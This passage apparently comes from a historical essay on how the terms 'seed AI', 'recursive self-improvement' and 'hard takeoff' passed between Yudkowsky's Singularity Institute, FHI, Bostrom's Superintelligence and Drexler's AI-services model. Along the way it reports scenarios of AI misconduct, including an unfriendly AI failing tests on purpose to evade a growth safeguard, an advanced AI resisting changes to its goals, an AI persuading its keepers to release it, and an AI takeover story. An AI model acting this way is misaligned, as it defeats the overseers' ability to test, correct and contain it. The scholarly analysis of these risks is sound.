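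In 2003, Bostrom wrote that the step from a roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take "days rather than years". This was the closest he came to what Yudkowsky's glossary called a hard takeoff, but he called it the singularity hypothesis and cited Vinge and Hanson. His main reason for expecting it was that reaching human level looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. That is plausible, but the second stage could still take decades even if it is easier.

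Bostrom knew the Institute's work by this time. In *Existential Risks* he cites Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI 0.9*, an early version of *Creating Friendly AI*, and thanks Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's founders, for comments. But he cites Yudkowsky on badly chosen goals, not on speed. His example is a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The 2003 paper has two more citations of this kind. One cites Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment as preliminary evidence that a superintelligence confined to a text screen could persuade its keepers to let it out. The other supports the statement that a superintelligence's top goal "should be friendliness". Bostrom was thus using the Institute's vocabulary for an AI's goals when he used none of its vocabulary for takeoff.

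### Sandberg's survey

Sandberg wrote his overview to sort out what people meant by "singularity", and he found nine meanings. He credits the intelligence explosion to Good and Yudkowsky, and lists the Singularity Institute separately for the bare idea that superintelligence will emerge. He adds two distinctions that apply to all nine. A singularity can be local, as in the "capability takeoff" of one entity or small group, or global, involving the whole economy. It can also be fast or slow, measured on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life or history.

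The Institute's glossary had defined hard takeoff as happening to a single mind, so it had no term for the outcome Hanson thought more likely, a very fast change in which no project gets far ahead. Sandberg's scheme includes this outcome because it treats whether growth will be fast and whether it will be local as separate questions.

Much of the overview is mathematical. It includes the equation X′ = gX^φ, used above to test Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement must fizzle or explode. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen had argued that knowledge can follow this equation only if the exponent φ is exactly 1. A smaller exponent implies that knowledge was zero at some past date, and a larger one implies that it will become infinite at some future date. Sandberg replies that a growth model need not hold for all time. A model that becomes infinite in 2050 might still describe 2040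 rather well. Newton's theory of gravity also yields infinities, which merely mark where the theory stops applying.

He also shows how little it takes to produce such an infinity, using variations on a model by Moravec:

| Growth law | Solution | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| X′ = (1 + log X)X | X = exp(e^t − 1) | Grows faster than an exponential but is always finite |
| X′ = (1 + log² X)X | X = exp(tan t) | Becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57 |

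At t = 1, the curve that stays finite is the higher of the two, at 5.6 against 4.7, so anyone who had only the early data could easily pick the wrong one. A smooth record so far is therefore compatible with either future, which is awkward for both sides of the takeoff debate.

The survey also includes a model that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published in 1985. It starts when machines reach roughly human level. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending adds machines to the community, so C′ = Rx, where R is the rate of spending. A larger community makes computing power improve faster, so x′/x = AC. Sandberg sets A so that computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If a year's spending initially buys as much research capacity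 as the existing community has, C and x become infinite in under five years. If it buys a hundredth as much, this takes a little over 21 years. The explosion comes from plentiful machine researchers making further machine researchers cheaper, and it doesn't depend on a seed AI because no machine in the model rewrites itself.

Yudkowsky had warned that people might mistake steady progress for a leap. Sandberg's survey expressed this as a formula in which machine intelligence grows along a straight line, a + bt, but observers perceive it as e^(a+bt) because they are poor at telling one subhuman level from another. For the intelligence explosion itself, however, Sandberg found "a notable lack of models". He suggested that modelling it might be the most important and the hardest problem in the field, since it seems to require some understanding of superhuman minds, or at least a limit on how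 fast they can grow. He thought the historical data on population and economic growth could probably neither support nor refute such an explosion.

### Why a late singularity might be sharp

Sandberg and Shulman's talk in Munich in October 2010 partly filled the gap. In their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010), they discussed an argument by Moravec, Solomonoff and others that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level AI. The usual reply is that fast computers are no use without the right software. Sandberg and Shulman asked what would follow if that reply were correct.

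If the software is the difficult part, computers keep improving while researchers look for the right idea. Suppose they find it fifteen years after a computer able to run one human-level AI becomes affordable, and that computing power per dollar has doubled every 18 months. The same money now buys enough computing power to run 1,024 copies. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and thought it could make the intelligence explosion rapid and sharp. If hardware is the difficult part, the first AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, and the explosion at first can't go faster than the hardware improves. Sandberg therefore expected an early singularity to be relatively soft and a late one to be sharp, and found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a late, smooth one.

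In an October 2005 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom had already noted something like the beginning of an overhang. He reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power, while general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. This supports the software side of the argument if Moravec's figure is right, but by Bostrom's own higher figure, the hardware was still several hundred times too slow.

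However, Sandberg's reason for expecting slow progress in software also counts against a sharp explosion. He argues that 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, because rare insights don't increase in proportion to the number of people looking for them, and each experiment depends on the results of the last. A thousand copies of an AI would have the same problem. Running one AI a thousand times faster might bring the insights sooner, but it would not shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. A late and fairly smooth singularity is therefore more coherent than he allowed.

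### The Salamon–Bostrom abstract

Salamon and Bostrom's abstract for a planned book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, is only a few pages long, but it was the clearest statement of the case for a rapid transition that anyone at FHI had yet written. They take "intelligence explosion" from Good and define it as a chain of events by which human-comparable AI leads, "fairly rapidly", to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Unlike Good's, their definition excludes a slow explosion, although they never say how fast "fairly rapidly" is. They do not repeat Bostrom's 2003 phrase "days rather than years".

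Salamon and Bostrom begin with past accelerations in economic growth. Early humans needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today the world economy adds as much every ninety minutes. These figures overstate how much growth has sped up, because a large economy adds any fixed amount sooner than a small one growing at the same percentage rate. Doubling times are a fairer measure. Hanson's estimates, which Sandberg reports, are 224,000 years for the hunting era, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. By this measure growth became about 250 times faster and then about 140 times faster, while the first set of figures implies 5,000 times and then a million. This hardly affects Salamon and Bostrom's conclusion, which is only that the present pace of technology does not guarantee that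 AI will improve at the same pace.

They then give four reasons to expect a fast transition once human-level AI exists:

- Software can run at high speed on better hardware, and if software was the bottleneck, that hardware may already be waiting.
- Software can be copied, so the number of digital minds can grow until it fills the available computers.
- Developers can edit and test variants of an AI more quickly than nature varies human beings, and over a wider range.
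- Recursive self-improvement may begin when an AI becomes better at AI design than the team of programmers that brought it to that point.

The abstract presents recursion as an addition to an argument that could stand without it, whereas Yudkowsky had put recursion first. Recursive self-improvement also begins later here than in the Institute's early texts. Salamon and Bostrom replace the gradual handover from the programmers with a high threshold, since the AI has to outdo a whole team of specialists. This threshold is easier to state and, at least in principle, to test for, but it leaves out the build-up from below human level that worried Yudkowsky in 2001.

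The last step of the argument combines the four reasons. If human effort is enough to produce the first AI, a large population of sped-up AIs should be able to improve on it quickly. Suppose 100 people took 20 years to build the first one, or 2,000 years of work in total. Ten thousand copies that think ten times as fast as a person would do the same amount of thinking in about a week. But if the next worthwhile improvement needed fifty times as much work as the first AI did, the copies would take a year, even if they never had to wait for experiments. So the conclusion still depends on the old assumption that improvements do not become much harder to find, though Salamon and Bostrom do say "may" at each stage.

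The word "takeoff" appears once, where Salamon and Bostrom write that the range of scenarios in which it is not fairly rapid seems "comparatively small, although non-negligible". This resembles Yudkowsky's keyhole claim, but he reasoned from the shape of growth curves, while they rely mainly on ordinary facts about software. Their argument is better because anyone can check that programs can be copied.

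Salamon and Bostrom's abstract uses "recursive self-improvement" but not "seed AI" or "hard takeoff". They write of "initial AI designs" where a reader of Yudkowsky would expect "seed AI", and say that many of these designs, if developed as far as recursive self-improvement, would act to maximize some measure of value. They cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the dangers and benefits of AI, but cite nobody for recursive self-improvement.

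The book came out in 2012 with a chapter of almost the same title by Muehlhauser and Salamon, without Bostrom. The chapter defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. In some ways it is more guarded than the abstract. Salamon and Bostrom had written that software minds can think faster on faster hardware, but Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that faster computers necessarily mean faster thought. They also refuse to tell detailed stories about the future, since a story with many probable steps can be improbable as a whole. That would exclude Yudkowsky's 2008 story of the e-mailed DNA. Neither text explains why Bostrom was no longer an author. He may have wanted to keep the subject for his own book, but that is a guess.

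### What each side took from the other

Bostrom had described recursive self-improvement in 2002, but in these texts he first uses the term in an abstract written with Salamon, who was from the Institute. Salamon may well have supplied the phrase, though the abstract doesn't show which of them wrote the sentence. Bostrom did not always use the term when he wrote with someone from the Institute. In their handbook chapter, he and Yudkowsky write only of "recursive scenarios", including one in which people with brain implants design better implants. They also credit Good with the hypothesis that an AI "could redesign itself or create a successor system", although Yudkowsky himself had added the self-rewriting AI to Good's idea.

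"Takeoff" is weaker evidence of borrowing. Economists had long used the word for the start of sustained industrial growth, and Sandberg's references include a paper by Hakenes and Irmen on whether "the take-off" was inevitable. He could as easily have taken the word from economics as from the Institute's writings. "Hard takeoff" would have been much clearer evidence, but neither Sandberg nor Bostrom uses it in these texts.

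Whether writers used "hard takeoff" probably depended more on the kind of publication than on the institution. Like the Oxford academics, Yudkowsky did without the phrase when he discussed the speed of AI in his chapter for Oxford University Press. Sandberg, Shulman's co-author, also did without it when he described their talk, although Shulman had put it in the title of a blog post two years earlier. Sandberg's account was itself a blog post, so the kind of publication does not explain everything. A LessWrong Wiki page reflects the usual division, listing a "Hard Take-Off Blog" among its blog posts and Sandberg's overview among its references. In the 2013 edition of Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, MIRI introduced Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and "recursive self-improvement".

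Yudkowsky had used the idea of "seed AI" in an academic volume, the 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite that collection as an example of the new field's name, but they took up only the term "artificial general intelligence" from it, not "seed AI". "Seed AI" later appeared in the title of an academic paper from outside Oxford, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy 2015), a year after *Superintelligence*.

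Ideas also went from Oxford to the Institute. The most successful was "existential risk", since Yudkowsky was citing Bostrom's paper on it as early as 2001. The same paper proposed a "good-story bias", the tendency to find a future plausible because it would make a good film. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use this idea to warn readers against asking whether AIs will be good or evil. Sandberg's survey gave the Institute's circle a reason to be careful with "singularity". *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a guide to Friendly AI posted on LessWrong, cites the survey for the word's many meanings, and Muehlhauser and Salamon cite it when they list the claims they do not defend.

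FHI's interest in brain emulation had a similar reception. Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. In 2010 the Institute issued *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (Shulman 2010), which argues that competition could favor groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. At the Munich conference where Sandberg and Shulman spoke, the Finnish writer Kaj Sotala presented *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala 2010), on the advantages an AI might have over people. He cites Sandberg for the point that several of these advantages would also apply to brain emulations.

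Sandberg also asked a mailing list what limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, a question that addressed the disagreement more directly than any of the terms did. He suggested seven candidates: economic growth, investment, evidence gathering, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), treated the list as a convenient set of objections to refute.

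The word "overhang" passed back and forth between the two groups. Yudkowsky applied it to the speed of chips in a 2008 blog post. Sandberg and Shulman used it in a 2010 paper to argue about when a singularity would be sharp, and Salamon and Bostrom cited that paper in 2011 to support the first of their own four reasons.

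## How did Superintelligence use "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement"?

In their 2011 abstract, Salamon and Bostrom wrote of "initial AI designs" and credited nobody with recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explained both "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement" on p. 29 of the hardback (later printings number the pages differently) and named his sources in two endnotes. The explanation is part of his account of AI, the first of five paths to superintelligence that he compares. The others are brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations.

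### From the child machine to the seed AI

Bostrom presents seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine. As he reads Turing, the child machine has a relatively fixed architecture and develops by taking in content, whereas a seed AI can improve its own architecture. A chess program takes in content when it processes a million games, and it would be acting as a seed AI if it also replaced its method of searching for moves with a better one.

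The contrast is slightly overstated, because Turing's experimenter also changes the architecture between one machine and the next. A seed AI differs in that it does the redesigning itself. Bostrom traces the idea from Turing, whereas Yudkowsky called Lenat's program Eurisko the first attempt at a seed AI. Bostrom treats Eurisko as a game-playing program (p. 12). It had won a war game in which players design fleets, and an endnote gives Lenat's estimate that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40.

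Bostrom writes that a seed AI at first improves mainly by trial and error, by acquiring information, or with its programmers' help. Later it should understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms and computational structures. It could reach that stage by becoming intelligent across many domains, or by passing some threshold in a single relevant one, such as computer science or mathematics. The second route is more alarming, because an AI that was bad at most things might still start to redesign itself. In 2001, Yudkowsky had also left open which of the two routes an AI would take.

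Bostrom's definition is looser than the Singularity Institute's. Yudkowsky's glossary listed self-understanding among the things a seed AI is designed for, but Bostrom expects it only in the later stages. A program that altered its own architecture blindly and kept whatever worked could therefore be an early seed AI under Bostrom's definition, but not under the glossary's.

A successful seed AI undergoes recursive self-improvement. An early version designs an improved version of itself, which, being smarter, may be able to design a better one still. Bostrom counts a seed AI that stalls before superintelligence among the harmless ways a project can fail (p. 120). Under some conditions, he writes, recursive self-improvement might last long enough to produce an intelligence explosion, in which a system goes from modest abilities to radical superintelligence in a short time. The system may start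 below the human level in most respects, as long as it has a talent for programming and AI research. The book is closer to Yudkowsky on this point than the 2011 abstract, which started the explosion from a human-comparable AI.

### Failure until the last component

Bostrom uses this model to warn that attempts to build a general AI might fail almost completely until somebody adds the last critical component. At that point, a seed AI might become capable of sustained recursive self-improvement.

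A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a mind needs ten components, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and that its performance is the ten qualities multiplied together. If one component is missing, performance is zero, even if the other nine are perfect. Ten components of quality 0.5 give a performance of about 0.001, while ten of quality 0.9 give about 0.35, so slightly less than doubling the quality of each component improves performance about 350 times. If performance were the average of the ten qualities instead, it would rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as the components improved.

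The warning thus depends on how much a partly finished mind can do. Many AI programs have been useful without being general, which counts against the all-or-nothing case. An observer could also test the components one at a time. The Institute's first milestone in 2001 was to get each part working in isolation, and a project that took this approach would have had some notice that it could not get from testing the whole system.

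Bostrom expects brain emulation to give clearer notice than AI, because researchers would probably emulate a roundworm, a honeybee, a mouse and a monkey before a person (pp. 35–36). But he adds that if the neuron models were the last part researchers got right, an emulation might go from useless to fully working in one step. He thinks it likely that somebody could in principle write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer of the time, and conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon have the insight to do it. He gives no calculation for this, and by his own 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power, such a computer was far too slow to run a human-level mind at human speed. The seed would therefore have to be either much cruder than a brain or much more efficient.

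### The credits

The two endnotes are on p. 266. In note 19 to chapter 2, Bostrom says that Yudkowsky introduced the term "seed AI" and cites *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, published in 2007, as an example of its use. Yudkowsky wrote that paper in 2002 and had described a seed AI on a mailing list in 1999, so a reader who relied on the note alone could date the term eight years too late. Bostrom's bibliography also includes *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2001 document with the glossary.

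In note 20 Bostrom attributes the scenario of repeated improvement to Good (1965) and Yudkowsky (2007), but he doesn't say who first used the words "recursive self-improvement". The attribution is fair as far as the repetition goes, but he doesn't mention there that Good's machine designs other machines, while Yudkowsky's rewrites itself. Bostrom's phrase about an AI that designs an improved version of itself fits both. On p. 74, where he is explaining the speed of growth, he remarks that improving oneself and designing a successor are equivalent for his purposes. He is right about speed, though the difference still matters for goals.

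Note 20 also contains an idea of Bostrom's own, that some steps in the sequence might simplify the AI's design without making it more intelligent, so that later improvements become easier to find. Suppose that each improvement takes an AI 100 days to find. If it first spends 60 days reorganizing its code, and each improvement then takes 40 days, it will still have found only one by day 100, but eleven instead of five by day 500. Yudkowsky's safeguard of "controlled ascent", in which a young AI stops if its rate of improvement suddenly jumps, would detect nothing during the 60 days of reorganizing.

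Ben Goertzel, who had co-edited the 2007 collection and was trying to build a general AI himself, gave Yudkowsky far more credit than the book's endnotes do. In a long review with the same main title, *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that nearly all of the book's core ideas had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's work, though he conceded that saying so was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had added many detailed ideas. He listed self-improving machines among the tenets that Bostrom and Yudkowsky share.

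Goertzel has a good case that Yudkowsky came first. He quotes a passage from *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, a year before Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence. In the passage, enhanced humans design further enhanced humans and an AI reprograms itself to run faster or smarter. But Goertzel cites a 2001 version of the essay, so the passage may be later than 1996. Even if Yudkowsky came first, Bostrom could have got the general idea from Good or Vinge. The term "seed AI" is the only thing Bostrom clearly took from Yudkowsky, and he acknowledged it.

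### Small teams, thieves and tests

Judging by the book's index, Bostrom used "seed AI" more than "recursive self-improvement" after p. 29. The index lists five pages for "recursive self-improvement" and 54 pages of the main text for "seed AI", 29 of them in the two chapters on what an AI should value. Index ranges tend to overcount, but Bostrom clearly used "seed AI" more to discuss goals than to discuss speed.

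Bostrom also used the idea of a seed AI to discuss who might build the first superintelligence. On p. 83 he writes that a seed AI might need insights from decades of work around the world, but that the last breakthrough might come from a small group or a single person. A small team could build a seed AI that is simple and requires only a few correct principles. If it needs many parts tuned to one another and filled with hand-made content, it probably requires a large project. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this question, and it creates a difficulty for the Institute. Yudkowsky had rejected the search for one master principle and described a mind of many interdependent parts, yet he planned to build it with a small private team. By Bostrom's reasoning, his design called for a much larger one.

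A small team's seed AI might also be stolen. Bostrom argues that an AI project has an advantage in keeping secrets, since an AI has no disgruntled employees whom a competitor could bribe or hire away (p. 79). But in note 4 to chapter 5 (p. 275) he adds that a seed AI could be especially easy to steal, because it is software that a thief could send over a network or carry out on a portable drive. Hanson had argued that leaks keep competitors close together. A stolen seed AI would help a rival more than a stolen blueprint, which shows how to begin, because the copy would include every improvement made so far. The thief would then be behind only in hardware and in knowing how to use the program.

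On p. 92 Bostrom restates the idea of a seed AI in his own terms. It must have low recalcitrance, meaning that it is easy to improve, and it must be good at making a system more intelligent. He thinks these traits might make an immature seed AI resemble a clever but socially inept person. He warns against expecting the same of a mature one, since a system that can improve its own intelligence can give itself the social skills it lacks.

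A few pages later, Bostrom uses both terms in a story about an AI that takes over the world (pp. 95–96). In the "pre-criticality phase", the programmers do most of the work on the seed AI. The name recalls the nuclear reactor in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, because physicists call a reactor critical when its chain reaction just sustains itself. The "recursive self-improvement phase" begins when the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. The definition on p. 29 is broader and includes any chain of self-designed versions. He also equates the phase with the period just after the AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The AI could cross these two thresholds at different times, since ten thousand copies of a mediocre AI designer might contribute more than a team of excellent human designers.

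Bostrom also raises an objection that applies to controlled ascent, although he does not use that name. Programmers might try to regulate a seed AI's growth by testing its intelligence or having it report its progress. An unfriendly AI could fail the harder tests on purpose until it was too strong to stop (p. 117). Yudkowsky's safeguard could work with an AI that wanted the programmers' guidance, but the programmers would need the safeguard most if they had failed to build such an AI.

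### When to give a seed AI its values

In the chapters on values, "seed AI" refers to the stage at which the builders can still choose the AI's goals. According to Bostrom, a very early AI cannot represent a concept such as human well-being, so the builders cannot simply write it in. An advanced AI could represent the concept, but it would have reason to resist any change to its existing goals. He would therefore like the builders to install the right motivation before the seed AI fully understands human concepts (p. 196).

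Bostrom considers motivational scaffolding, in which the seed AI starts with simple interim goals that the programmers later replace. The interim goals could include welcoming the replacement. The danger is that the AI becomes powerful too soon and keeps the interim goals for good (pp. 191–192). He sees more promise in value learning, in which the final goal stays the same and the AI keeps learning what that goal means.

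Bostrom draws directly on the Institute's design work in Box 11 (pp. 197–198), where he explains Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal that an AI should treat its goals as hypotheses. The AI starts with the aim of bringing about some property F, about which it knows little except that the programmers are probably describing F when they talk about friendliness. They can tell it, for example, that misleading them is unfriendly. The AI gives this statement a high initial probability but can revise it. It should also consider how the statement reached it, so that it can correct a typing error or a confusion in the programmers' thinking and do what they were trying to tell it.

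Someone still has to connect F to friendliness in a mind whose concepts will change completely as it grows. Bostrom calls how to do this an open question, and describes value learning as a research program rather than a usable technique (p. 201).

### What happened to the design program

Box 11 is about an AI's goals. The Institute had also written at length about how the rest of an AI's mind should work, but the book's account of seed AI includes hardly any of this.

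| | Singularity Institute, 2000–2002 | *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Five levels, from code to deliberation | A few general features, such as learning and handling uncertainty |
| Self-understanding | Part of the definition | Expected in the later stages |
| First signs of progress | Separate parts that work, then one choreographed thought | None specified |
| Friendliness | Part of a seed AI, in Yudkowsky's 2002 formula | A separate problem |
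| Builder | The Institute's own team | Anyone from a lone programmer to a very large project |

Bostrom explains at the start of the discussion (p. 23) that nobody had a blueprint for a general AI, and that he certainly would not have published one if he had. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had put his designs on the internet and at first wanted an open-source project. The difference reflects the worry that a published design would help whoever was least careful, though the Institute's documents never came close enough to a working design to test this.

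Bostrom's definition leaves out Yudkowsky's five levels and covers any AI that can improve its own architecture. It would therefore still hold if the levels turned out to be the wrong way to divide up a mind, whereas Yudkowsky's account of how a seed grows would be in doubt. But Bostrom's definition offers little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular program is a seed AI, or how near it is to the later stages. Yudkowsky's milestones were crude, but a programmer could at least have tried to meet them.

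### Drexler's alternative

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both kept the idea of a single system at the center of the process. The main Oxford challenge to it came from inside FHI. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had helped Bostrom with the research for the book. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report that FHI issued as his views alone, Drexler (2019) objected that earlier studies had cast AI as the mind of a rational agent pursuing its goals. He argued that they had taken this model from an idealized picture of human decision makers, while real AI systems were developing into something quite unlike minds.

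Drexler set out the alternative as a chain of questions in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it. Automating AI research leads to "recursive technology improvement", which leads to comprehensive AI services, a range of systems that can together do any task people can do, and more. The generality comes from being able to develop a new service for each new task, so no single service has to be generally intelligent.

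Drexler keeps the word "recursive" but drops "self". In a system of separate AI services, one might write training programs while another designs chips. Better chips speed up the writing of training programs, and better training programs produce a better chip designer, but neither service changes its own code. If a and b are the levels of the two services and each improves at a rate proportional to the other's level, then da/dt = mb and db/dt = ma. Starting from a = b = 1, both grow as e^(mt). Yudkowsky's equation gives the same curve for an AI that puts all its gains back into itself. Growth can therefore be just as fast without a self-improving agent, and an observer could not tell from the curve alone which process produced it.

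Drexler's model allows for both an intelligence explosion and agents. In Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, automated research causes an intelligence explosion before anyone has built a single general agent. Pablo's (2022) entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki quotes Drexler's description of agents as a class of products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

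The two models differ most over control. A seed AI keeps its goals each time it rewrites itself and has a motive to protect them, so its builders may get only one chance to choose them well. A translation service has a limited task and does not influence what replaces it. People can test it, withdraw it or buy a different one, and a mistake in one service need not spread to the rest. Giving an AI the whole of human values is therefore much less urgent, because no single system needs them all.

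*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but is skeptical of many of his conclusions. Defenders of the older picture can find one reply to Drexler in an endnote Bostrom wrote five years earlier (p. 274). He suggests that if a seed AI and another system are good at enhancing each other, both should be treated as parts of one larger system. This works for the speed of growth, as the two equations show, but not for goals, because calling a group of services one system does not give the group a purpose or a reason to resist being switched off.

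Bostrom's warning about powerful search is harder to answer. A program that searches widely for solutions may find one that meets the stated criteria but isn't what anyone wanted (pp. 187–188), even if the program has no goals of its own. For example, a service told to reduce the number of reported faults might make faults harder to report. This is a good reason to doubt that services would be safe, but it doesn't affect whether they would come first.

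Another reply is that people will build agents anyway. An owner who wants money rather than any particular service has a reason to want a system that finds its own opportunities and acts on them. AI services that can do AI research should also make such an agent easier to build. The seed AI would then come at the end of Drexler's process instead of at the beginning. But it would arrive in a world that already has many very capable AIs, whereas the superintelligence in Bostrom's takeover story has no peers.

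For the older picture to hold, a single integrated system would have to pull ahead of all the separate services. Bostrom gives one reason to expect this. He argues that the parts of an AI need not have their own interests, so it avoids much of the waste and disloyalty found in large organizations (p. 79). But he was comparing an AI with organizations run by people, and services are software that need not have private interests either. The companies that own the services do have such interests, and may keep their best tools from one another. A single system that held all the tools would avoid that problem, but it would lack whatever its competitors had discovered and kept secret.

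## How did "hard takeoff" become slow, moderate and fast takeoff?

Bostrom took "seed AI" from the Singularity Institute, but not "hard takeoff". Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, on the speed of an intelligence explosion, never uses the phrase. Bostrom writes instead of slow, moderate and fast takeoffs, and does not explain the change. He says he avoids "singularity" because people have used it confusedly and in too many senses (p. 2). He may have avoided "hard takeoff", a phrase from mailing lists and blogs, for the same reason.

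### A fixed start and a fixed finish

The Institute's hard takeoff could start anywhere from "prehuman" to human-equivalent intelligence. Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine roughly matches the human baseline (pp. 62–63), which is the general intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. Later the machine may reach the civilization baseline, where it equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, which is vastly above the civilization baseline. Somewhere on the way the machine may pass the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. The crossover can come at different levels of capability, because it depends on how much of the work the machine does itself.

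Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 levels. If they moved, tools that made people more capable would postpone the start of the takeoff even if the machine stayed the same. A harder problem is that he treats intelligence as a single quantity. Suppose a machine passes the average adult at mathematics in 2030 and at managing people in 2045. The takeoff could have begun in either year or at any time between, depending on how much weight each skill gets, so estimates of its length could differ by fifteen years. Bostrom acknowledges that the scheme ignores some complications.

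Bostrom separates when a takeoff starts from how long it lasts because the two questions need different evidence. The first depends on how hard it is to reach the human level, and the second on how hard it is to go on from there. Someone could consistently believe that human-level AI is a century away and that strong superintelligence will follow within a week. Yudkowsky had made much the same point with Fermi's reactor. The answers may still be connected, as Sandberg and Shulman suggest when they argue that a late start makes a sharp rise more likely. Bostrom also mentions a third question, how much of the world economy will take part, which had been Hanson's main concern.

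### Three speeds

Bostrom's three classes differ in how long the takeoff lasts and in what people have time to do about it (pp. 63–65).

| Class | Duration | What people have time to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test one approach after another, train experts, campaign, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing systems to the problem, but not develop new ones |
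| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, take some simple step that they planned in advance |

In a slow takeoff, most of what people prepare beforehand turns out to be useless because better solutions appear along the way. In a fast takeoff, those preparations are nearly all humanity has to rely on, and people may not notice it happening.

The moderate takeoff is the most political of the three. A small group might keep its project secret throughout the takeoff, or a government might discover the project and nationalize it. If cheap digital workers flood the labor market over a few years, mass protests could push governments to raise unemployment benefits or guarantee everyone a living wage. Bostrom thinks small groups could have unusual influence during such a takeoff.

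He considers a slow takeoff improbable, judging by how much effort goes into an AI and how hard it is to improve. But he concedes that there is no historical precedent for anything faster. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia, the Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries, and a change this large has never happened within a few years "outside myth and religion" (p. 65).

Bostrom defines the classes by how a takeoff compares with the pace of human institutions. That suits a book about what people should do, but it makes the boundaries rather arbitrary, and he does not keep to them. At the start of chapter 5 (p. 78), a fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, and a slow one lasts many years or decades. A three-week takeoff therefore fits no class in chapter 4 but is fast in chapter 5, and an eight-year takeoff is moderate in chapter 4 but arguably slow in chapter 5.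 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, repeats the chapter 4 version and considers it in line with common usage, but adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

Other critics object to measuring takeoff in calendar time at all. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, some would rather measure it by the work people need to do to align AI systems, meaning to give them the right goals. Two years would be enough time if that work takes six months, but not if it takes twenty years. This measure is closer to what Bostrom cares about, but calendar time is easier to use because nobody knows how much alignment work is necessary.

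### Was a hard takeoff more than a fast one?

The earlier texts only partly support the idea that "hard" meant a sudden jump, or a jump by one project alone, and that Bostrom lost this meaning when he switched to classifying takeoffs by duration.

| | Hard takeoff in the 2001 glossary | Hard takeoff in the 2008 debate | Bostrom's fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence | A self-improving AI, or the first brain emulations | The human baseline of 2014 |
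| End | Strong transhumanity or superintelligence | Superintelligence, without an exact definition | Strong superintelligence |
| Time | Days or hours | No fixed limit | Minutes, hours or days |
| Does one project pull ahead? | The definition concerns one mind and ignores rivals | Yudkowsky expected it, Hanson did not | A separate question |

The glossary's definition does not require a discontinuity. An AI that improved at a steady exponential rate and reached superintelligence in three days would have made a hard takeoff. In 2008, Yudkowsky listed his five sources of discontinuity as reasons to expect a hard takeoff, not as part of its definition. The definition concerned a single mind but did not require it to be ahead of others. By 2008, however, people who used the phrase usually had in mind an abrupt rise by one project, which was more than the definition required.

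Bostrom's diagram still follows one system at a time, because it plots the capability of the most advanced system in the world. But it doesn't show whether this is always the same system. If one project reached the human baseline first and a rival reached strong superintelligence first, the diagram would show a single takeoff.

On p. 69 he also imagines an AI that jumps from below human level to radically above it without stopping in between. In his scheme this is an extremely fast takeoff. But his classes would not reflect a jump that ended just above the human baseline. If an AI made that jump overnight from far below the baseline, then took forty years to reach strong superintelligence, its takeoff would still be slow.

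The end point of a takeoff changed much more than any other part of the definition. The Institute's takeoff could end at strong transhumanity, where the AI is as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Bostrom's ends only when the AI is far above all of humanity combined, so in this respect "fast" is a more demanding term than "hard". An AI that went from human level to strong transhumanity in two days, and then needed two years to reach Bostrom's end point, would have made a hard takeoff by the 2001 definition and a moderate one by his.

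### A six-month lead

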